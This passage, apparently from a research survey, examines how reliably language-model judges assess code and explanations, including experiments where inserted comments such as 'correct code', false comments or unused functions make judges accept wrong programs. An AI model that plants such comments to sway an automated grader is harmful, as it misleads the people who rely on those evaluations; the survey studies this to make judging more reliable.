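| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% | 44.7% | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20.8% | 43.3% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6% | 37.4% | 20.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.5% | 18.5% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.9% | 34.4% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

GPT-4o-mini rejected 56% of the correct programs when they had no comment, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 79%, so the low figures for these last two judges don't mean they judge well.

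The claim of expert authorship had almost no overall effect on five of these six judges, and raised GPT-4o's false acceptance rate by only 2 points. It raised CodeLlama-34B's rate more, from 79% to 92%. CodeLlama-34B is an older model specialised in code, and the researchers tested it only on Python. These are net changes, so some verdicts could have flipped in each direction and cancelled out.

The two-word comment had a much larger effect than the expert comments. It raised false acceptance by 8 to 25 points, and more than tripled it for Llama-3.1-8B. Stronger assurance can't explain the difference, since the expert comments also contained promises of success, sometimes with a guarantee. One possible reason is that the prompt told the judge to finish with the word "correct" or "incorrect", and the two-word comment contained one of them. If so, the effect might be weaker for an ordinary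 explanation, which seldom contains the verdict the judge has to give.

The comment also made judges accept more correct programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate rose by 16 points for correct programs and by 17 for wrong ones. Applying Cai and colleagues' formulas to the averages for the six judges shows the same pattern as with images. The threshold c fell by 0.3 to 0.9 for every judge, meaning they accepted code more readily. Their ability to tell correct code from wrong code, d′, changed by no more than about 0.1 in either direction.

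When one judge compares several writers, a stricter threshold would correct for a comment that appears on every program, but not for one that only some writers use.

### False comments that judges believed

Moon and colleagues also tested a change that is closer to a wrong explanation of code. They had a model write two or three comments that used terms from the problem but misdescribed what the program did. The share of correct programs that the judges rejected then rose by 15.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 24.5 for GPT-4o and 27.4 for Llama-3.1-70B.

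In one published example, the judge accepted the false comment as accurate, relied on it in its reasoning and concluded that a correct program was wrong. It could have checked the comment against the code below it. The results don't show how often this happened. A judge could also have noticed that a comment was false and rejected the program for bad documentation, although the prompt asked only whether the code worked.

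False comments made judges reject more wrong programs too, so their verdicts on those programs improved. GPT-4o's false acceptance rate fell from 40.5% to 23.3%. Someone who tested only wrong programs could mistake this drop for better judgment.

Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases and reason through them without running any code. On Python programs, the "correct code" comment then raised false acceptance by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. However, this prompt also lowered the judge's overall accuracy on programs without comments from 71.6% to 66.8%.

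### Longer code and longer explanations

Like praise, unused code can make a judge more lenient. Moon and colleagues inserted working functions that the programs never used. Adding one had no consistent effect across judges, but Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more Python programs as the number of unused functions rose. It accepted 36.5% of the original wrong programs, 50.3% with four added functions and 53.4% with eight. It also accepted more of the correct programs, and its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones, barely changed (1.18 with no added functions and 1.16 with eight). The researchers note that they can't separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity.

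Evidence about the length of explanations is mixed. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 judges' preferences with those of people who used coding assistants. For chat, the researchers used 500 examples in which a user had asked for help with code and chosen between two models' replies. Another model compared each pair of replies on ten qualities, and the researchers estimated how much each quality influenced the users' and judges' choices.

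Four judges gave significantly more weight than people did to a quality called "Code Explanation and Clarity". On the log-odds scale, the difference was 0.36 for GPT-5, 0.33 for o3-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.28 for Skywork Critic, a model trained to judge. If people were evenly split between two replies that differed only in how well they explained their code, a difference of 0.36 would make GPT-5 choose the better-explained reply about 59% of the time.

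The researchers measured whether a reply gave clear and detailed explanations, though they summarise the result as judges preferring longer explanations and people preferring shorter ones. Detailed explanations are usually longer, but a judge that favours detail does not necessarily reward padding, and the prompt told the judges to ignore length. The comparison also does not show that the judges were wrong, because it did not measure whether the explanations were true. A user who already understands the code may prefer less explanation even when all of it is accurate.

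The preference didn't extend to other kinds of coding help. When a model completed code inside an open file, GPT-5 and several other judges gave less weight than people did to explicit, clear code. Judges of completions often favoured the code that most obviously worked.

Robinson and Kummerfeld's judges rated code summaries one at a time, and the scores had almost no relation to length, which is evidence against a general preference for longer text. But the summaries were short, while half of the chat replies were longer than about 5,500 characters, so length had less room to affect the scores. The format may matter too, since a judge rating a single summary for accuracy doesn't have to choose between texts. A judge comparing two replies needs some reason to prefer one, and extra detail is an easy difference to find.

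### Confidence and hedging

None of these experiments varied only how fluent, confident or hedged a code explanation sounded while keeping its claims fixed. Moon and colleagues list sensitivity to expressions of uncertainty among the known weaknesses of model judges, but their closest test of hedging was the comment about a beginner, which expressed doubt about the code. It affected most judges more than the expert's assurance did. GPT-4o-mini's false acceptance rate halved, but its false rejection rate rose from 56% to 71%. Llama-3.1-70B's judgments hardly changed. The comment both described the author as inexperienced and warned of possible errors, so its effect can't be attributed to the warning alone.

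A cleaner test could start from the wrong explanation of `last_items`, that a request for 0 items returns an empty list. Researchers could write it in three versions, in which the request "returns", "clearly returns" or "appears to return" an empty list. The correct explanation would need the same three versions, because otherwise they could not tell whether confident wording made the judge more lenient towards all explanations or made it miss the error.

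Fluency would be the easiest of the three to vary, since researchers can make the grammar clumsy without changing any claim. Hedging is harder because it can change the claims themselves. "This appears to return an empty list" is weaker than "this returns an empty list", and a judge could reasonably treat it more leniently even though both would mislead a programmer. They would have to decide before the test whether accepting the hedged version counts as a false acceptance.

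## Explanations of refused requests checked against an exact answer

In the study of refused requests (November 2026), Arunkumar asked three judges whether explanations were correct and what would happen if someone acted on them. For two of the judges, the question about consequences was far better at identifying which explanations would help the person refused. But most of the unhelpful explanations were incomplete rather than false, so rating them highly for correctness was not necessarily a mistake.

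### Seven rule systems written as programs

Each of the seven rule systems is a program that takes a set of facts about a request and returns "allow" or "deny". Arunkumar adapted three of them from US federal regulations on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four from existing code. Two of those four come from example policies in Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, and two from templates for Gatekeeper, which checks requests to run software on a computing cluster. One template, Open Policy Agent's *privileged containers*, reports a violation when a request would start a container (a packaged program) with special privileges and isn't an update.

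The programs are simplified. Each has 5 to 10 facts with a few possible values, and the food-assistance program covers only people who live alone. Arunkumar checked them against the outcomes that the regulations require and listed the provisions that the programs leave out. One known error remains, because a rule about private documents also applies to creating a document. The oracle therefore gives exact answers about what these programs do, but an agency might decide a real case differently.

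The explanations resemble accounts of why a function returned a certain value. But the rules in the published housing example are short English statements with legal citations, and ordinary source code may be harder to judge.

These systems often refuse a request for more than one reason. According to Cedar's documentation, one rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that permits it. Benefit rules work similarly, since any one disqualifying condition is enough for a refusal. In the food-assistance program, 70% of the refused combinations of facts have more than one reason for refusal. That figure counts every possible combination once, so it isn't an estimate for real applicants.

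### A family with two reasons for refusal

In the housing example, a family has a low enough income and no disqualifying history, but its net assets are over $100,000 and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars the family under eCFR's *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets*, the federal rule behind this part of the program.

Gemma-4-12B explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, which "precludes admission regardless of other qualifying factors". The explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but it doesn't mention the home.

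To check the explanation, a language model first lists the facts that it presents as reasons, in this case only the assets. The oracle keeps all the other facts as they are, tries every possible value of the listed ones, and runs the program each time. If any run allows the request, the explanation gives recourse, meaning that the person could get a different decision by changing what it cites. These are the possible outcomes for the family when its other facts stay the same:

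| Net assets | Suitable home | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Over the limit | Owned | Refused (the original application) |
| Within the limit | Owned | Refused |
| Over the limit | Not owned | Refused |
| Within the limit | Not owned | Allowed |

Gemma's explanation lets the oracle change only the first column, so the oracle can reach the second row but not the last. The explanation gives no recourse, and a family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again. An explanation that named both facts would pass. The omission matters because the regulation exempts a home that the family is offering for sale, so a family that knew about the second obstacle might be able to remove it.

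The oracle never changes what the person asked for. If a student asks for one kind of grant, the oracle does not count a change that would only make a different kind available.

A reason can also consist of several facts. Formally, it is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. In *Procedure without Judgment*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) describe a rule that blocks an AI agent's action when the data contains credentials, the destination is one of two listed domains, and the tool can send data out. Changing any one of these facts stops this rule from applying. To find a reason, they start with all the facts and consider each in turn, removing it if the remaining facts still guarantee the refusal.

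An explanation gives recourse if it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The family's two reasons have no fact in common, so the explanation has to cite a changeable fact from each. If all the reasons share a changeable fact, explaining any one of them in full is enough.

In six of the seven systems, the reasons for a refusal rarely overlap. When a refusal in these systems has two or more reasons, an explanation that cites only one doesn't show the user how to get the request allowed in at least 95% of cases, whichever reason it cites. In the seventh, Cedar's GitHub example, the reasons share a fact about the user's role, so citing any one of them is enough.

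The oracle's test is lenient because it counts an explanation as giving recourse if any change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change to make. Arunkumar asked three small models to tell people exactly what to change. Between 25% and 34% of their explanations passed the test, but following the advice as written worked for only 17% to 21%.

### High ratings for explanations that are true but incomplete

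Twenty models, from small open-weight ones to Claude Opus 5.5, explained 210 refusals in two to four sentences each. Most of the refusals had several separate reasons. GPT-6 Luna, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B then each judged 2,800 explanations, 20 for every combination of writer and rule system. The judges saw the facts, the rules, the decision and the explanation. In one reply, they gave three ratings from 1 to 5:

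- whether the reasons in the explanation were true of the case;
- whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named as reasons;
- how good the explanation was overall for the person refused.

The last three columns below give each rating's AUROC for separating explanations that give recourse from those that don't.

| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | Correctness | Outcome | Overall quality |
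|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

These figures can't be converted into false acceptance rates, because they involve no cut-off.

Averaged over the published results for the 20 writers, the share of explanations that gave no recourse was about 36%. It ranged from 1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to 77% for Gemma-3-12B. The judges still rated most explanations 4 or 5 for correctness, which could look as if they accepted many wrong ones.

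But going by the published rates, roughly nine in ten of the explanations without recourse named at least one reason in full. A judge that gives Gemma's housing explanation a 5 for correctness has scored it properly, because the explanation leaves something out but misdescribes nothing. It would have been false if it had given the family's income as a reason or said that the assets were the only obstacle.

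Arunkumar measured fidelity, which is whether an explanation names a reason that the program actually applied. On refusals with several reasons, fidelity had an AUROC of 0.49 for recourse, no better than guessing, so even a perfect check of correctness would have failed to predict recourse. GPT-6 Luna's correctness ratings scored 0.62, higher than a strict answer to the question would have, perhaps because the judge lowered its rating for some omissions. When a refusal had only one reason, fidelity had an AUROC of 0.93 for explanations by the small open-weight models.

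Comparing the judges' correctness ratings with fidelity is a fairer test of whether they noticed which explanations named a true reason. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On average, the writers named a reason that the program had applied in about 87% of their explanations. The judges rated close to that share 4 or 5, so they were about right on the total despite hardly being able to tell which explanations named a true reason.

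This doesn't establish how many false explanations the judges accepted, because an explanation can fail the fidelity test without being false. For example, it might name only one of the three facts that make up a reason. In Cedar's GitHub system, only 58% of the small open-weight models' explanations passed the fidelity test, but 91% gave recourse. An explanation that cites an irrelevant fact does misdescribe the decision. About 14% of the facts that writers cited belonged to no reason, but the published results don't show how the judges rated explanations with such errors.

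A judge can look reliable because its ratings rarely change. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected judges whose verdicts were stable under irrelevant edits. On a scale from 0 to 1, these judges scored 0.945 for ignoring harmless edits but only 0.319 for responding to edits that changed the quality they were judging. A similar test here would add the missing reason to Gemma's explanation. The outcome rating should then rise sharply, and the correctness rating should not change.

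Judges also have trouble detecting missing grounds when a general rubric mentions them. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges decisions about contracts, policies, regulations and basketball trades, and the reasoning behind them. Among correct decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol separated complete from incomplete reasoning with an AUROC of only 0.53, and the best of 17 evaluators reached 0.58. Llama-3.1-70B accepted 89% of the incomplete reasoning. Some of these acceptances may have been correct under the judges' instructions, which allowed harmless omissions, whereas the labels required every necessary ground.

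### One question per call, and the judges' own explanations

Answers given in one reply can affect each other. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges that handle images as well as text, attributes this to models writing ratings in sequence, so that each rating can depend on the earlier ones. To avoid such effects, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly has judges assess one criterion at a time.

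Arunkumar repeated the test with GPT-6 Luna on 700 explanations, asking one question per call. The AUROC for the outcome question was 0.97, compared with 0.96 when the judge answered all three questions together. The AUROC for overall quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so asking for the quality rating straight after the outcome question had improved it.

Even alone, the quality question did far better than the correctness question. It asked how good the explanation was for the person refused, which may have been enough to make the judge assess whether it would help them. The judge may also have rated explanations higher if they cited more facts. In the full set of 20,375 explanations, the number of facts cited predicted recourse with an AUROC of 0.75.

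All three judges were also among the 20 writers, so they could have favored their own explanations. Leaving out each judge's own explanations changed no AUROC by more than 0.005, so self-preference can't account for the results. But each judge had written only 140 of the 2,800 explanations it rated (5%), and removing so few could hardly have changed the totals. The check doesn't show whether a judge rated those 140 more leniently.

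### Why a consequence can be easier to check

To check whether Gemma's explanation is correct, a judge can confirm that the family's assets are over the limit and that this bars them from housing. It can then stop, since nothing in the question directs it to the home. To predict the outcome if the family had fewer assets, it has to go through the rules again, which should bring it to the rule about home ownership that the explanation omits. This question has a definite answer, because the family would still be refused housing under that rule. A judge asked only about correctness has to decide for itself whether an omission counts as an error.

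The outcome question also had an advantage in this test, because it asks for almost exactly what the oracle computes. GPT-6 Luna's score of 0.97 shows that it could usually apply a short set of rules to a changed case, but not that questions about consequences are better at catching false statements in general.

Some judges can't answer the outcome question reliably. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.67 on it, below both the 0.75 from counting facts in the full set and its own 0.84 for overall quality. It was also the weakest writer of the three, with explanations that gave recourse 77% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-6 Luna and 97% for Gemma-4-31B. It may have overlooked the same rules as both judge and writer, though three judges are too few to establish a pattern.

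The method would be harder to use on a description like the wrong explanation of `last_items`, because someone first has to think to ask about 0. An explanation of a refusal already names the facts to change, so the judge doesn't have to search for a revealing case.

Explanations of bugs are more like explanations of refusals, because they also name something to change. If two faults each make a test fail, an explanation of one can be true even though fixing that fault won't make the test pass. A judge could reasonably accept this explanation if asked only whether it is correct. The judge would have to consider the rest of the program if asked whether the test would pass after fixing only that fault.

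## Explanations of bugs and algorithms judged with a reference answer

A judge that already has a correct account of a bug only needs to compare the explanation with that account. Three studies from 2026 used reference answers to assess explanations of bugs, algorithms and scientific code. Each study compared its judges with people on at most 24 texts, and few of those texts were wrong. Larger experiments in other subjects had judges grade the same answers with and without a reference, and the judges accepted far fewer wrong answers when they had one.

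### Twelve bugs and six criteria

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (April 2026) uses 12 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in Java projects. Each bug was ported to Python by hand, along with a test that fails because of it, so that models couldn't simply remember the original fix. Without any explanation of the bug, three models fixed the Java versions in 72% to 78% of attempts and the Python versions in 31% to 50%.

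Each explanation passes or fails on six criteria. A judge decides whether it identifies the problem correctly, gives a clear chain of causes, suggests concrete next steps and is brief. A program checks the other two, readability and references to the code.

Twelve people, mostly graduate students in computer science, graded 24 explanations by GPT-5-mini on the four judged criteria. GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast each graded the same explanations 12 times. The people saw a short description of the true root cause, but the researchers don't mention showing it to the models, so the people may have had a reference answer that the models lacked.

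| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Agreement | Agreement if a judge passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem identification | 91.0% | 92.5% | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Clear chain of causes | 78.1% | 93.4% | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Concrete next steps | 90.3% | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Brevity | 58.3% | 90.3% | 57.9% | 58.3% |

The researchers conclude that judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria. But on all four criteria, a judge that passed every explanation would have agreed with people slightly more often than the average judge did. On problem identification, it would have agreed with people more often than any of the three judges did.

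People gave 288 grades for problem identification, and 26 of them were fails. The published rates imply that the judges passed the explanation in 21 to 23 of those 26 cases, or 81% to 88%. The 26 fails were minority opinions, so these aren't false acceptance rates. On average, 91.0% of the raters agreed with the majority on an explanation, which is exactly the share of grades that were passes. The two figures can match only if each explanation was passed by at least half its raters. The raters as a group therefore considered none of the 24 explanations wrong about the problem, and the study can't show whether the judges would have caught one that was.

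GPT-5-mini wrote all 24 explanations and was the strictest of the three judges on every criterion, so it showed no sign of favouring its own work.

### A wrong diagnosis that passes the automatic checks

Suppose a test calls `last_items` with n set to 0 and fails because the function returns the whole list instead of an empty one. A model could give this explanation: "The call to `last_items` fails because of the check on L2. When n is 0, that check sets n to the length of the list, so the code returns every item."

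This is false because 0 is never greater than the length of a list, so the program skips line 3. The fault is in line 4. But the explanation passes both automatic checks. The readability check requires a US school grade level of 12 or below on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses only sentence length and syllables per word. This explanation scores about 6. The other check requires at least two references to the code, such as line numbers or function names. The explanation has "L2" and `last_items`, and "L2" counts even though it is the wrong line. A correct explanation that mentioned line 4 once and named no function would fail.

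The total score counts all six criteria equally. The wrong explanation is also brief, so it would get 3 out of 6 even if the judge recognised that the diagnosis was wrong and failed it on the other three criteria. The researchers describe both automatic checks as rough proxies.

### Explanation scores and successful repairs

The researchers also tested whether explanations helped models fix the bugs. Each model explained the bugs using different combinations of the code, the failing test, the error message and other information. It then scored its own explanations and tried to fix each bug with an explanation in the prompt. A fix counted as successful if the failing test now passed.

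These are the success rates for explanations based on three pieces of information:

| Model | No explanation | Lowest-scored quarter | Highest-scored quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 31% | 35% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 34% | 89% |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 42% | 38% | 71% |

All three models did much better with their highest-scored explanations than with their lowest-scored ones. When they had only one piece of information, the gap was 11 to 14 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

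DeepSeek did 16 points worse with its lowest-scored explanations than with none, and Grok did 4 points worse. A wrong diagnosis could plausibly send a model to the wrong line. But the rates without explanations come from only 36 attempts per model, three for each bug, so even DeepSeek's gap could be due to chance.

The link between scores and repairs doesn't prove that good explanations caused the repairs. An easy bug is easier both to explain and to fix, and the researchers didn't compare high and low scores within the same bug. They found that scores on the criteria about the problem, its causes and the next steps predicted success better than scores on readability, brevity or references to the code.

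GPT-5-mini's scores are also hard to reconcile. In the main experiment, its explanations averaged 1.36 points out of 6 when it had all the available information. In the comparison with people, it judged explanations produced in the same way and passed 84% to 90% of them on each of four criteria, which adds up to about 3.5 points before the automatic checks. The researchers don't explain the difference.

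### Solution plans compared with a correct plan

In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had models describe in words how they would solve a programming-contest problem before writing any code. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, saw the problem, the model's plan and a correct plan by the person who had set or tested the problem. It then decided whether the model's plan would handle every valid input within the time and memory limits.

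To check the judge, a medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics labelled 22 plans that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 11 problems. The medallist found 15 right and 7 wrong, and recorded the cause and severity of each error.

| Question | Plans | Judge agreed with the expert | Agreement from always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the plan correct? | 22 | 18 (82%) | 15 (68%) |
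| Why is it wrong? | 7 | 5 (71%) | 5 (71%) |
| How serious is the error? | 7 | 3 (43%) | 3 (43%) |

Cohen's kappa was 0.611 for correctness and 0.152 for severity. The researchers give no false acceptance rate, but with four disagreements about correctness, a kappa of 0.611 is possible only if the judge accepted one of the seven wrong plans (14%) and rejected three of the 15 right ones (20%). With so few wrong plans, the 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance rate runs from under 1% to 58%.

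The results on cause and severity are weaker than they look. Five of the seven errors were wrong algorithms, so a judge that always gave "wrong algorithm" as the cause would have agreed with the expert just as often. Hadhoud and colleagues treat the severity ratings as exploratory.

A reference can help a judge notice a missing step. The correct plan for a problem called Dependency Flood computes, for each point in a network, the longest path that ends there and the longest path that starts there. GPT-5's wrong plan computed only the first. A judge that has the correct plan can find the omission by comparing the two plans, instead of having to work out for itself that the second calculation is needed.

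Test results give some support to both the expert's and the judge's verdicts. None of the seven plans that the expert called wrong led to a program that passed the contest's tests, while 12 of the 15 that the expert called right did. Hadhoud and colleagues also had the judge label plans by 19 models for 83 problems, without seeing the resulting programs. Its verdicts correlated with whether those programs passed, at between 0.39 and 0.79 depending on the model.

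### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *Solver to System* (November 2026), researchers planted errors in physics simulations and asked models whether each program was valid and why. Gemini 3.1 Pro then graded 488 explanations from cases where the model had correctly called a program invalid. This judge had a different kind of reference, a working version of the faulty program, and also saw a note on the symptom that the planted error should cause.

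An expert and the judge agreed on whether the explanation contained a false claim in 18 of 20 cases. The judge caught all four explanations in which the expert found a false claim, and flagged two of the other 16. With only four wrong explanations, the judge's true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 60%.

In one case, the researchers reversed a sign in the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly reported that the simulation produced meaningless numbers and attributed them to the calculation of a shock wave's speed. The judge rejected this explanation because that calculation was identical in the working version.

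According to the judge, when Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before answering, 21% of its explanations made a false claim about the code and 31% identified none of the real errors. At its higher reasoning setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash made false claims in only 3.2% of cases and always found at least one real error. A judge that checked only the final verdict would have accepted all 488 explanations.

### The same judge with and without a reference

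None of these three studies tested a judge both with and without its reference, so we can't tell from them how much the reference helped. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, compared judges with and without a reference on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar cells. They computed the correct answers from a database, and about 80% of the models' answers were wrong. The judges saw each answer with the correct answer, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with only the question. Each cell gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

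| Judge | Correct answer | Retrieved material | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.1% / 2.3% | 8.9% / 33.2% | 11.1% / 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10.3% / 16.6% | 30.1% / 40.9% | 45.7% / 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.0% / 7.3% | 25.6% / 44.5% | 58.0% / 22.4% |

The reference answer reduced both kinds of error for every judge, while most of the prompt changes tested on commit messages reduced one kind and increased the other.

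In the part of this experiment closest to code, a model answered each question by writing a database query. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers when it was given only the question and answer. Adding the query and its results helped it detect mistakes such as computing a mean instead of a median, but it still accepted 26.0%. When it had the correct answer for comparison, it accepted 0.8% of the wrong ones.

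Judges given a reference probably can't do much better than these results. They had the correct value and a rule for how far an answer could differ from it, so they often had to do little more than compare two numbers. A code explanation, however, can make many claims, and a reference may cover only some of them.

Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found a similar effect on open-ended answers in three languages. They first tested how much the judges knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of their correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings, though this figure is not a false acceptance rate. The changes generally matched people's judgments on a smaller sample.

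### Why a reference helps

Without a reference answer, a judge has to know or work out the right answer before it can grade a response. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) bases its model of judging on this idea. But judges may not work out the answer even when told to. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems. A judge instructed to solve each problem and compare the results accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading, it accepted 1.2%.

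Zhou explains the difference with a bound. If a judge solves a problem independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was 7% in this experiment. A rate of 71.9% means that the answer it was judging influenced its own solution. A correct reference avoids both problems, because the judge doesn't have to solve anything and has a fixed answer to compare with.

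For `last_items`, the reference could be the sentence "If n is 0, the code returns the whole list". A judge would only have to notice that this contradicts the wrong explanation. Asking the judge to commit to its own answer first is less reliable, because it might overlook the zero case or get it wrong. Even with a reference, the judge has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, since explanations seldom match word for word.

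### When a reference misleads

A wrong reference can do more harm than none. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges on the values that AI agents pass to software tools. When the researchers replaced the correct reference value with a wrong one, four judges on two benchmarks accepted 20 to 58 percentage points more of the wrong values and 15 to 57 points fewer of the correct ones. But judges don't always follow a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. An outdated code comment would be a risky reference, since a judge might trust it over the code.

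An incomplete reference mostly causes false rejections. Of the 624 answers judged against references in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), 5 were judged too leniently and 66 too strictly, mostly because the references left out valid answers.

A reference answer can also make a judge worse when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges of news summaries the original article, which made their complaints more precise. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Judging code summaries is similar, because the judge already has the code and there are many good ways to summarise it. Robinson and Kummerfeld's judge agreed less with developers when it was also given a reference summary.

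The same problem affects bug fixes. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge did worse with one correct fix as its reference than with a list of requirements that people had edited to allow other solutions. In the contest study, four of the 15 correct plans also used a different method from the reference, and Hadhoud and colleagues instructed the judge in their prompt to accept valid alternatives. References probably work better for judging explanations of bugs than for judging summaries, because a failure usually has fewer correct explanations than a function has good summaries.

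### Why new code seldom has a reference

In all three studies of code and algorithms, someone knew the answer before a model explained anything. The descriptions of the 12 bugs relied on fixes that developers had already made. Problem setters and testers wrote the correct plans, and the simulation researchers had planted the errors. References can also be hard to produce. Hadhoud and colleagues note that annotating contest plans can take several hours and that very few people are qualified to do it.

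A developer who asks a model why a new program fails has no such reference. Anyone with a correct explanation would have little reason to ask for another, and the root cause often becomes certain only after someone has fixed the bug. Code that used to work is a partial exception. The last working version can serve the same purpose as the valid simulations, because it shows the judge which parts have changed. It doesn't help with code that has never worked, or with a function that nobody has documented yet.

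Developers can still use old bugs with known causes to measure how often a judge accepts wrong explanations. They would need to hide the causes from the judge, because its error rate with references is a poor predictor of its error rate without them. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend a similar check, grading a sample with references before relying on a judge that has none.

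## Students' explanations of code, graded by reading and by rebuilding the program

Programming courses produce many wrong explanations of code that teachers have already graded. In an "explain in plain English" question, students see a short piece of code and describe what it does. A judge can grade the answer by reading it, or a model can write a program from the answer and tests can check whether that program behaves like the original.

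### What teachers count as a good answer

This is a Python version of a question from a large first-year course, which Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, used in their research:

```python
def foo(values):
    x = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > 0:
            x += v
    return x
```

"It adds up the positive numbers" is a good answer, and "it counts the positive numbers" is wrong. A student might instead write that the code sets x to 0, goes through the values, adds each one above 0 to x and returns x. This is true, but many teachers would fail it because the question asks for the code's purpose.

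Fowler (2024), in *Strategies and exercises for assessing code writing and reading ability at scale*, interviewed teachers who ask students to explain code. The grading standard that emerged was that an answer should be technically accurate, high-level and unambiguous. Only the accuracy requirement tests whether the explanation is correct, so a teacher can mark down an accurate line-by-line answer for not being high-level. A judge that passes that answer disagrees with the teacher but hasn't accepted anything false, so teachers' grades alone can't give a false acceptance rate.

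### Judges that read the explanation

In *Automated Assessment of Students' Code Comprehension using LLMs*, Oli, Banjade and colleagues (2024) had language models compare students' line-by-line explanations with an expert's. When given worked examples and prompted to reason step by step, the models did about as well as smaller models trained for the task.

The group's next study, *Can LLMs Identify Gaps and Misconceptions in Students' Code Explanations?* (2024), required models to find what was missing or wrong. Despite the title, no student wrote the explanations. The researchers started with expert explanations of 98 Java programs and GPT-4's explanations of Python versions, and made 2,888 altered copies:

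- 932 were still correct but had typos, synonyms or missing words.
- 1,296 lacked two consecutive sentences.
- 660 were wrong. The researchers put a typical beginner's mistake into the code, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and changed the explanation to match the faulty version.

Some of the explanations counted as wrong may be true. In `foo`, for example, replacing `>` with `>=` makes no difference, because adding 0 doesn't change the total.

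Three graduate students assessed the models' feedback on 220 explanations. They recorded whether it was accurate and relevant, whether it correctly identified the error ("diagnostic") and whether it was constructive. Their agreement was very high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 to 0.97. These are the diagnostic scores, for Java and then Python:

| Model | Prompt with reference explanation | Prompt without it | Worked examples | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained |
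|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.44 / 0.49 | 0.43 / 0.44 | 0.38 / 0.48 | 0.58 / 0.59 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.28 / 0.32 | 0.20 / 0.30 | 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 0.62 / 0.65 |

With prompting alone, GPT-4 scored below 0.5 every time. A reference explanation barely helped, although references greatly reduced judges' errors on questions about solar cells. The incomplete explanations were copies with two sentences removed, so if the reference was the original text, a simple text comparison could have found the missing sentences. GPT-4 seems to have strayed from the task, since its feedback was often about grammar and structure.

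Preference training targeted this habit. It combines ordinary fine-tuning with training on pairs of responses, here the correct feedback and GPT-4's own, to raise the odds of the correct feedback relative to GPT-4's. Two small models trained this way outscored the fine-tuned GPT-4. Their scores may partly reflect familiarity with the programs, because a random split of 2,888 explanations of 98 programs would put most programs in both the training and the test data.

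A judge can reject a wrong explanation and still get a low diagnostic score. According to Oli and colleagues, models could detect that an explanation was wrong or incomplete but struggled to identify where. Llama 3, however, often praised faulty explanations. Prompted models were also too strict. For 27% of the fully correct explanations, they reported false problems or focused on superficial matters such as formatting. When a correct explanation had typos or other small flaws, they reported nonexistent faults 34% of the time.

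*Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) tested graders on 3,064 of real students' answers to 17 questions. Most of the graders were 86% to 88% accurate. In Fowler's dissertation, graders in this range did about as well as the average teaching assistant.

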